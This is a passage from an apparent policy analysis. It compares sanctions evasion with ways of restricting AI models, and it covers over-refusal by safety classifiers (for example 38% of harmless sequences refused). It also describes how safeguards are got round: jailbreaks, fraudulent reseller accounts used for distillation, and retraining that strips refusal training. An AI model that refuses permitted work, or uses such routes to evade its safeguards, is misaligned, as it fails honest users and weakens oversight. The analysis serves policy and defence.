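Lundqvist and Hultman compared three countries with different humanitarian exemptions. In Syria, aid groups had to apply for permits for some of their work, and the slow, uncertain process hurt civilians who needed help. Somalia had a general exemption, which they call the current gold standard, but armed groups still obstructed aid and the exemption tended to leave out local organisations. In Sudan, where exemptions were weakest, government interference was among the main obstacles, and a foreign licence would not necessarily have removed it. Lundqvist and Hultman couldn't isolate the effect of the exemptions because all three countries were at war and received different amounts of aid.

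In December 2022 the UN Security Council extended the general approach to all its sanctions regimes. Resolution 2664 allows the UN, its partners and many other aid organisations to make payments and provide goods needed for humanitarian work, even where this would otherwise breach an asset freeze. The exemption applies only to asset freezes, so a UN ban on exporting machinery to North Korea still stands. Countries with their own sanctions have to write their own exemptions, as the United States did later that month. The resolution removes much of the legal risk for aid groups, but banks still have to check that a payment qualifies. The complaints about lost donations that Chatham House reports were made after the resolution was adopted.

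An official can address the bank's doubt more directly with a comfort letter, writing to confirm that a particular payment would not break the rules. This helps with a large, well-defined shipment of medicine, but the letter covers only that transaction, and other banks handling the payment may not trust it. Writing a letter for each small transfer would recreate the backlog that general licences avoid.

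Wind-down periods are meant to soften the shock to businesses that have contracts with a target. When the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian aluminium company Rusal in April 2018, it gave customers about two months to end their dealings. Buyers pulled out at once anyway, and the price of aluminium rose by about 30% within two weeks. The Treasury extended the deadline repeatedly and lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Rusal's main owner gave up control. A short wind-down may not reassure a business that doesn't know what will happen when the period ends.

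All these remedies weaken the sanctions somewhat. Tostensen and Bull call exemptions a form of "leakage", though they add that most observers blame most leakage on uncooperative governments, black markets and corruption.

### Who lost access in June 2026

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic led to an unusual kind of over-compliance. Banks that over-comply usually drop customers who bring in little money, but Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans, so it cut off its most valuable customers too.

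The users who lost access included security teams that relied on Mythos 5, businesses such as Legion LegalTech that had built products on Fable 5, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. British lawmakers, cited in Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation), said that hospitals and researchers were also using Fable 5 when it went offline.

Very little is publicly known about what these users lost. The lawmakers' remark shows that hospitals used the model, but not that any patient suffered. Legion dropped its lawsuit before a court could assess any damage. Nobody has published an estimate of the users' total losses.

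Maldonado expects the lasting harm to come from buyers' caution, as they split their work between suppliers and hesitate to use the most capable American models for critical operations. She calls this "a real tax on productivity". This is a prediction in an opinion piece, and spreading work between suppliers also protects customers from ordinary outages. Her point about foreign customers is more troubling for a regulator. Those customers have learned that Washington can cut them off without warning, which gives them a reason to choose an open-weight Chinese model that Washington can't recall.

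These harms have been much smaller than those of sanctions on countries. Even the lower end of the Lancet estimate is hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, while nobody has linked any deaths to the loss of Fable 5. That model had been available for three days before it became unavailable for 19, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Users who lose a chatbot can often adapt quickly, as Italian programmers did after a regulator's order took ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023. The harms could grow as hospitals and power companies come to rely on particular models for years, and as models take over tasks that no employee still knows how to do.

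### What an AI order would need

An order should define its exemptions by facts the developer can check within hours, such as which organisation holds an account. In sanctions terms, Lutnick's original letter required individual permits, while his exemption of 26 June was closer to a general licence for named institutions. A regulator could prepare a list of exempt institutions before any emergency, as the company in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario did for emergency services.

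The list of exemptions should include hospitals and other essential services, security teams that defend important systems, and outside researchers testing the repair. It should always include the developer's own staff, whatever their nationality. Exemptions for tasks rather than institutions would be harder to apply. An exemption for "defensive security work" has the same problem as the generator in Iraq, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it.

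Institutions can also abuse an exemption or lose control of it. An attacker who steals an exempt hospital's password gets the same access as the hospital, so the exemption should cover only what each organisation needs. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records does not need the model to write exploits.

The developer also needs protection from prosecution for honest mistakes. Anthropic might have kept more users connected if it had known that following an agreed checking procedure would protect it. The order could name the procedure and require the regulator to answer questions about doubtful cases within a day. Without such a safe harbour, the developer, like the bank, has an incentive to read every exemption narrowly, and so do the cloud providers and software companies that resell the model.

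Advance notice is harder to arrange, because warning honest customers also warns attackers. Tostensen and Bull describe the same problem with asset freezes, where public debate in the Security Council gives targets time to move their money. A regulator could split the order, requiring the developer to block the dangerous capability and close the suspect accounts immediately, but giving other customers a week or two to test a replacement for the remaining functions. If the danger is too broad for that, customers would at least need automatic access to an earlier version, a written notice they can show their own clients, and a date by which the regulator will review the order.

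The regulator should also record the harm as it happens. Chatham House recommends collecting baseline data before sanctions begin, and Majdzadeh wants health officials to track shortages and delays without waiting for deaths. Before a restriction on an AI model begins, the developer could report how many customers in essential services depend on the model. Afterwards, the regulator could publish how many lost access, how long exemption requests took, and which services failed.

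## How are targeted measures evaded?

A restriction that hurts honest users may still fail to stop the people it targets. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to block requests for software exploits. A criminal who relied on the model for exploits may evade the block by opening an account under a false name or finding a jailbreak, and keep using the same model. The criminal may instead switch to a different model that writes exploits about as well, which is called substitution. The developer can fight evasion with identity checks and better filters, but it has no control over a competitor's model, and neither does the regulator if the competitor is abroad.

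Lawyers distinguish evading a rule, which is illegal, from avoiding it, which is legal. SOC ACE's *Illuminating the Role of Third-Country Jurisdictions in Sanctions Evasion and Avoidance (SEA)* (2023) covers both, from shell companies to oil smuggling. The distinction matters for punishment but helps little in judging whether a measure works. A chip designed to fall just under an export limit breaks no rule, but it may still give the buyer most of what the government wanted to withhold.

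### Evasion of UN sanctions

Reliable figures on evasion are scarce because people who break sanctions don't advertise it, as the research organisation Security Council Report (2013) notes. In its 56 early episodes, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium found that targets sent goods through third countries and front companies, disguised or reflagged ships, stockpiled supplies and relied on family members. Biersteker later reported that corruption and crime increased in 69% of 63 episodes, which he attributes to the strong incentives that prohibitions create. Some smuggling networks outlive the sanctions, as in the former Yugoslavia, where smugglers could turn to other crimes once the embargo ended.

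The consortium found less evidence of evasion in most failed attempts to constrain a target than in successful ones. For signalling, it suggests that there was little evasion because the sanctions had little effect. Failed coercion, however, was associated with many kinds of evasion. So a regulator who sees users trying hard to get past a new filter can't conclude that the filter has failed, since users would have no reason to evade a filter that did nothing.

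Some measures fail outright. In February 2012 the UN banned charcoal exports from Somalia, which helped finance the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Exports rose from 9 million sacks a year in 2011 to a rate of 24 million by 2013. Kenyan soldiers, in Somalia under UN and African Union mandates, took part in the trade. UN monitors identified firms and individuals shipping charcoal to Dubai, but by the time they reported, nobody had acted against them.

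Security Council Report suggests that some of what people call sanctions-busting may simply be a lack of enforcement. A UN panel reported that Ibrahim Bah, an arms and diamond trader under a UN travel ban, was living openly in Sierra Leone. The government then secretly sent him to Senegal without an escort. Powerful states often undermine sanctions too. One study found that at least one permanent member of the Security Council had undermined the credibility of about three quarters of the arms embargoes threatened between 1990 and 2006, by supplying weapons or speaking against the embargo.

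### Oil and machinery after 2022

The sanctions on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine show that the effect of sanctions depends heavily on the product. After the EU banned Russian seaborne crude and the G7 capped its price, the countries behind these measures cut their purchases by about 91% within a year, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026). The total volume Russia sold hardly changed, because other buyers took the oil. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) describes how India, which had not joined the sanctions, agreed to buy far more Russian crude at a discount. Russia lost some revenue on each barrel, and India gained from the lower price.

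Specialised equipment is harder to redirect, so Russia has had to get it by evasion. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the EU exported €30,000 worth of power generation equipment to Russia in June 2024, down from €35 million three years earlier. Over the same period, Turkey's monthly purchases rose by 42%, or about €14 million, to €48.6 million. Even if all of that increase went on to Russia, it replaced less than half of the lost trade. Other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, also bought more.

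Researchers estimate the total diverted trade by looking for Western exports to Russia's neighbours that are much larger than normal and assuming that the excess continues to Russia. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, puts such trade at €1 billion to €3 billion a month. Some of the excess may be the neighbours' own demand, but Bjørtvedt (2025), of the Norwegian firm Corisk, reports that Western export data agree with Russian customs records. Goods still reach Russia, but he finds that its imports have fallen while their cost has risen quickly, and that closing the gap through Belarus made the routes longer.

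*Economic Power in International Trade* separates these effects with two numbers. The first, δ, is the share of the original trade that continues despite the ban. The second, τ, is the share of the displaced trade that finds no other partner. The part of the trade that the target really loses is then

(1 − δ) × τ.

The baseline δ is 0.10, meaning that a tenth of the banned trade continues. For crude oil, τ is between 0.05 and 0.10, so Russia loses only 4.5% to 9% of the original trade. For machinery and specialised inputs, τ is between 0.50 and 0.80, so the loss is 45% to 72%. This range of τ is a judgement, since nobody has estimated it directly. Still, an equally well-enforced ban could do about ten times as much damage to trade in machinery and specialised inputs as to trade in crude oil.

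### Chips just under the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips used to train AI models. The rule applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, responded with the A800, a version of its banned A100 with the same computing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It also made the H800, a similar version of the more powerful H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

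The Commerce Department closed this gap a year later by restricting chips based on their total computing power and its density instead of their connection speed. Chinese internet companies had expected the change, and the Financial Times reported that they had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s. Biersteker and van Bergeijk say that sanctions hurt most when they are unexpected, because targets that expect them stockpile and find new suppliers.

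Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's computing power but more memory and faster access to it. Training a model depends mainly on computing power, while running a finished one often depends on memory, so the H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in training but a good one for answering users' questions. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export the H20 to China. It agreed to allow sales that summer, and in December it announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

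Each change in the threshold led to a product just below it that kept whatever the rule didn't measure. A rule for AI models could have the same effect. If a regulator restricts any model that scores above 80% on a hacking test, a developer has a reason to release one that scores 79%, or one that does badly on the test but well at similar tasks.

Smugglers have supplied China with chips that Nvidia could not sell there. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Chinese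 companies can also rent banned chips in data centres abroad, which the export rules have generally allowed.

The controls still had an effect. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, and China could not easily replace them. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chips are also physical objects that one company designs and very few factories can make, so a government can at least find where the supply begins.

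### Tornado Cash

Software that runs without an operator is harder to target. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger kept by thousands of computers. People deposit cryptocurrency in a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes the deposit and withdrawal hard to connect. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change or stop the central programs. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals had laundered money through it, including more than $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

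Tornado Cash's programs kept running after the sanctions, but its website went down, GitHub removed the code for a time, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked requests. Deposits fell by 68% in the 30 days after the sanctions, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Each user who left also made Tornado Cash less useful for the others, because it hides people less well when fewer of them use it.

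The North Korean hackers mostly switched mixing services. They used Blender until the Treasury sanctioned it in May 2022, then relied more on Tornado Cash. After August 2022 they moved to a new service, Sinbad, which the tracing company Elliptic believed was Blender under another name. American authorities seized Sinbad in November 2023. In March 2024 Elliptic saw the hackers using Tornado Cash again, apparently because few other large mixers were left.

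Six users of Tornado Cash had meanwhile sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. The law lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that programs nobody can own, alter or switch off are not property. It said it was up to Congress to fix any gap in the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025. Prosecutors still pursued the people behind it, and in August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

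To restrict an open-weight model, a government would have to act on the services around it, such as download sites and cloud companies. This would deter casual users, as it did when the United States sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. A US appeals court later ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property and so could not be blocked under the sanctions law. That ruling may matter less for models, since a company that publishes weights often keeps copyright in them, which a court might treat as property.

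In other ways, a model is harder to restrict than Tornado Cash. A downloaded model works just as well for one user as for many, whereas Tornado Cash needs many users to work. Chainalysis and Elliptic could measure the effect of the sanctions because every Tornado Cash deposit is visible on a public ledger. A model running on someone's own computer leaves no public record, so a government would have little idea whether its order had reduced misuse.

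### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Researchers had an early chance in Italy to observe how users respond when a government order makes a hosted model unavailable. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority found that OpenAI was collecting personal data illegally. According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), OpenAI made ChatGPT inaccessible in Italy from 31 March to 28 April, when it met the authority's demands.

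Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the change in Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with the change among programmers elsewhere in Europe over the same days, to cancel out the effect of shared events such as holidays. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the country banned ChatGPT, then recovered. To measure evasion, they compared Italy with a group of other places whose combined data had resembled Italy's before the ban. They found a significant rise in the use of tools for getting round censorship, based on Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is.

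The revised version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of their code as well as the amount. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly did more and better work after the ChatGPT ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Its summary of results leaves out the large overall drop in output, which people still quote, and the use of circumvention tools, so the evidence of evasion rests on the first version.

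This evidence is still suggestive. OpenAI had to block a whole country, but users could easily get around the block by appearing to be somewhere else. The data on searches and Tor cover the general public, so they can't show whether the programmers who recovered had evaded the ban, found another tool or gone back to working as they had a few months earlier. In 2023 few chatbots were as good as ChatGPT, which gave people a reason to evade the ban. A user who lost one leading model today could more easily replace it.

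### Resold accounts and distillation

Some users have a stronger reason to keep using one particular model. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but in February 2026 it reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies used resellers that hold large numbers of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to that model within a day.

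Sanctions authorities have the same problem with front companies. Lists of blocked names need constant updating, as Early and Cilizoglu point out, and targeted sanctions are no cheaper to enforce than broad ones. Closing one account at a time may achieve little against a reseller. *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025) uses 12 years of UN panel reports to map the country's whole evasion network and work out which members to pursue first. An AI developer could do something similar with payment details and patterns of use, particularly if it and its competitors shared what they found.

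The companies wanted the answers for distillation, which means using them to train their own models. Those models can then substitute for the developer's. The developer may close the reseller's accounts within a few weeks, but the new models keep what they learned, and the companies that made them decide what safeguards they have.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and distilling a competitor's model is not in itself illegal. But it breaks OpenAI's and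 Anthropic's terms of use if the purpose is to build a rival.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stopping the resellers would make good substitutes rarer, but if the other two are right, the substitutes would still arrive, perhaps a little later. The number of exchanges is not enough to tell who is right, because a model may learn a great deal from 16 million answers or only refine what it can already do.

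### How far behind are open-weight models?

Regulators have the least control over substitutes that are open-weight models, but these used to be clearly worse than hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using a combined index of many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. Part of the difference may come from the change in method.

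Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. It had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot tried to limit misuse but still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor, and nobody can now withdraw the weights.

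If open models trail hosted ones by only a few months, restricting one hosted model mainly delays misuse. Defenders can use that time to repair the flaws the model could find. After that, the order may no longer stop anyone willing to switch to an open model, though it still burdens the customers who stay. However, open models could be three months behind in general ability and a year behind in designing an attack on an industrial control system, so a regulator needs to know the lag for the specific danger.

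### What determines how much leaks

The formula for Russian trade also works, roughly, for a restricted model. If δ is the share of misuse that continues on the model itself, through jailbreaks or false accounts, and τ is the share of blocked misusers who find no adequate replacement, misuse falls by (1 − δ)τ. For example, if a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests and half of the people it blocks find no adequate replacement, misuse falls by 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Improving the filter to stop 99% raises the reduction only to 49.5%. With the original filter, if three quarters of those blocked find no adequate replacement, misuse falls by 67.5%. Once a filter is fairly good, the availability of replacements matters more than perfecting the filter.

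The numbers are invented, but the June case fits the pattern. Anthropic found eight other models that could write the same exploit as Fable 5. If that is right, τ was close to zero for this task, and restricting Fable 5 alone would have done very little to prevent such exploits. Officials were thinking of harder attacks, for which they believed nothing else on the market was as good as Mythos. If they were right, τ would have been much higher for those attacks, and a restriction would have prevented more.

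How easily an attacker can replace a blocked model depends on the quality of the alternatives as well as their number, and how much quality matters depends on the task. Almost any model can write a convincing scam message, so blocking the best one does little to prevent scams. If only the strongest model can carry out an attack, the attacker has no easy substitute. In many cases between these, the attacker can switch, but the replacement makes more mistakes or takes longer. The formula counts this attacker as having lost nothing, so it understates what the restriction achieves. A regulator could test the likely replacements on the dangerous task before issuing an order, whereas Anthropic ran such tests afterwards.

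Cooperation among states affects both δ and τ. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that a target has fewer ways to evade sanctions or divert trade when more countries take part. But according to Clingendael's *Dealing with Third-Country Involvement in Sanctions Evasion* (2025), a third country is neither subject to another government's sanctions nor obliged to enforce them. Since 2022, the EU, Britain and the United States have responded by pressuring companies and countries outside their borders, which has caused some legal and diplomatic problems. The UN rarely imposes such *secondary sanctions*, which punish those who help a target. The consortium found the UN's secondary sanctions highly effective, but it had few cases to study.

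Most of the strongest AI models come from the United States and China, so substitutes for a restricted model would come from fairly few countries. An American order covering all American developers would remove several substitutes at once, but it would leave the Chinese ones and could send them customers, much as the embargo sent India cheap oil. An agreement with China to restrict the same capability would do far more, but each side would have to trust the other to enforce it on models that anyone can copy. Even then, people could still use weights they had already downloaded.

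## Can one dangerous capability be blocked while the rest stays available?

Developers have five main ways to block one capability while leaving the rest of a model available. They can train the model to refuse, screen its traffic with safety classifiers, send blocked requests to a weaker model, remove knowledge from a finished model, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. The last two are meant to change what the model knows, not only how it responds.

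| Method | Time to deploy | Running cost | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weeks | Almost none | No, a little retraining undoes it |
| Safety classifiers | About two weeks for one technique, longer for a whole subject | Extra computing on every request | No, users can run the model without them |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | Days, if a classifier already exists | Weaker answers for some honest users | No |
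| Removing knowledge after training | Weeks | Almost none | Hardly, retraining brings the knowledge back |
| Filtering the training data | Months | Almost none | Largely for factual knowledge, much less for skills |

Anthropic's work on Fable 5 provides the times for classifiers. The other times are rough estimates.

### Refusal training

A developer can reward a model during training for declining dangerous requests. This takes little compute to run, because no second system has to monitor the traffic, but the underlying ability stays in the model.

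A model that refuses most dangerous requests may also refuse many harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, gave three Claude models sequences of toxins and of harmless proteins. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins but also 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and only 7% of the harmless sequences, while Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. The difference between Sonnet and Opus on toxins is small enough to be chance, but Sonnet refused more than five times as many harmless sequences. Some of these refusals may have come from filters around the models rather than the models themselves, since both look much the same to a user.

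Some developers barely use refusal training. In July, British and American government testers jointly examined Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or run cyberattacks. Better refusal training would not have lasted long, because Moonshot published the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues write in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that people can consistently undo existing protections of this kind with a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights.

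### Classifiers and the case of Fable 5

A developer builds a classifier by writing rules about what to block and allow, producing example conversations that fit the rules, and training a smaller AI system on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made such a system more accurate while using less computing power. The new version judges each answer together with the request that led to it, while the model is still writing, whereas an earlier version checked requests and answers separately.

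The system works in two stages to save computing power. A very simple classifier, called a probe, screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only sends conversations on for a closer look.

The earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation. The new one flagged 0.05% and used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read everything. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts found such jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but with a lot of effort.

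These results concern weapons, which few people ask about, whereas Fable 5 needed classifiers for cybersecurity, which many of its users deal with every day when writing software. Anthropic also used classifiers for biology, chemistry and distillation. In Anthropic's tests, which included no attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made progress towards one in a short initial test.

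#### The safety margin

Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into harmful (such as building a chain of exploits), ambiguous (such as looking for flaws in a program), and harmless. Its classifiers blocked the harmful and ambiguous requests. They also blocked a safety margin of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic says it made much larger than in any earlier launch.

The margin leaves room for error. Many jailbreaks unlock only requests close to the line, and with a wide margin those requests are probably harmless. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this group. If a developer set the line exactly where dangerous behaviour starts, any small mistake would let a dangerous answer through.

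The safety margin also affected honest users. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that figure includes correct blocks, according to The Hacker News (2026), so false alarms affected even fewer. Security specialists were among those who reported them. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

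The classifier that Anthropic added in June to satisfy the government caught more harmless coding requests. Its block rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. A classifier could block a known technique almost every time and still miss half of the new ones, so the figure doesn't show how much exploit-writing Anthropic's classifier stops overall.

#### Narrowing the block

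Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Over several weeks it then removed many of the false alarms by adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. The change mostly helped people with everyday health and school questions, and virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

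The next version, Fable 5.1, interrupted users of Anthropic's coding tool over cybersecurity about 60% less often, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further drop of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November. Together, the two cybersecurity reductions would mean that Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many such requests as Fable 5 did, but Anthropic measured them on different sets of products. The company says the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1.

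So most of the blocks in June resulted from releasing the model quickly. But blocks can also fall without the classifiers becoming more accurate. Part of the drop in 5.1 came from a decision to let users look for software flaws, which the classifiers had previously been designed to block.

Classifiers also reduce privacy. To catch attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It has since developed a system that lets those customers store the data on their own cloud servers.

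### Why accurate filters still block mostly harmless requests

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in a thousand would be harmful.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

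dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Here p is only 0.00001, so f matters far more than d. Raising detection from 99% to 99.9% would catch about one more harmful request a day. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged, would avoid blocking about 95,000 harmless requests a day. Even then, only one in 50 blocked requests would be harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 100,000.

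Blocking 100,000 harmless requests may still be worth it if one of the 99 harmful requests blocked with them would have helped somebody build a biological weapon. It is harder to justify if all 99 were clumsy attempts at scams.

False alarms are also rarely spread evenly. Suppose one request in a hundred concerns computer security, and a filter blocks all of those and nothing else. Its false-alarm rate is only about 1%, but no defender can use the model for security work.

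A developer can reduce the damage by using some detectors only to monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers, it receives a short instruction to assess the conversation and score its priority for human review. On Fable 5, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

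An honest user may never notice a false alarm of this kind, although somebody has to review the flags. Because the assessment happens after the model has answered, it is soon enough to counter an operation that needs thousands of answers but too late if a single answer does the harm.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, another model normally answers it, and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers biology requests. A programmer whose harmless question triggers the filter therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic found that, with this fallback, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

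One coding test gives a rough idea of how much stricter safeguards can reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9% of the tasks and Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, solved 55.8%. Fable 5.1 probably scored lower largely because some tasks were rerouted to weaker models. A five-point drop on a test of general coding is noticeable, but far smaller than the loss of the whole model.

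Rerouting a request to a weaker model blocks a dangerous capability only if the weaker model lacks it. Opus 4.8 could write the same exploit that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so rerouting their request to Opus would not have stopped them from getting it. A regulator who wants to prevent only added risk can accept this, but one who considers the ability itself too dangerous would have to restrict Opus 4.8 as well.

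A developer can also weaken the answers without telling the user. Willison (2026) noted that, at Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to do this with some requests related to developing AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Secrecy may make a block harder to study, but it also keeps honest users from reporting mistakes and makes it hard for outside testers to tell whether a safeguard is working or the model is just bad at the task. A government order should therefore require the developer to notify users.

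### Removing knowledge after training

Rerouting and classifiers leave the dangerous ability in the model. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove it from a finished model. In one such method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model on dangerous texts until those texts scramble its internal activity. The developer also trains the model on harmless texts to preserve its other abilities.

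Unlearning costs far less than building a new model, and developers can apply it to a model already in use, but the targeted knowledge usually comes back. *Deep Ignorance*, borrowing a comparison from earlier research, describes such training as a thin wrapper around abilities that remain underneath. A few hundred steps of retraining are typically enough to restore them. Unlearning can still be a useful extra layer of protection on a hosted model, where customers can't change the weights without the developer's help, but it adds little once the weights are public.

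### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't recall what it never learned, so one way to block a dangerous capability is to leave the relevant material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* tested how well this works by training several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or less). The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some learned from all the data, and others from data without the biology most relevant to weapons.

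The filter first searched each document for words from a list of suspicious terms and kept the roughly nine in ten documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to drop. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list flagged, around 8% of the total.

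The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for knowledge about biological weapons, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which is more than ten times better than the methods applied after training.

Filtering has two important limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies, so a hosted model would need classifiers too. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses is also presumably less helpful to people who study them for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers, and tests of unrelated abilities don't measure how much they would lose.

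#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a version of this method to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in it. It then had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, with the software's normal defences switched on. The released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the uncut version. It still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor, K3, which scored 33.3%, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

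The cuts may have achieved so little because they came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top. Moonshot removed security material from the later training data and security exercises from the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for solving them, but whatever K3 had already learned was still there. Moonshot also kept the general programming tasks, and a model that gets better at understanding and repairing code probably gets better at breaking it. Facts about a particular virus are easier to leave out, which may be why filtering worked better in the biology experiment.

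Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It did not want an open model to push the limits of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own measurements, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, without the cuts, but scored 81% with them. Maier takes the principle seriously but notes that 81% is "a high absolute figure" for a model that anyone can download.

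### Why security research is hard to separate from attack

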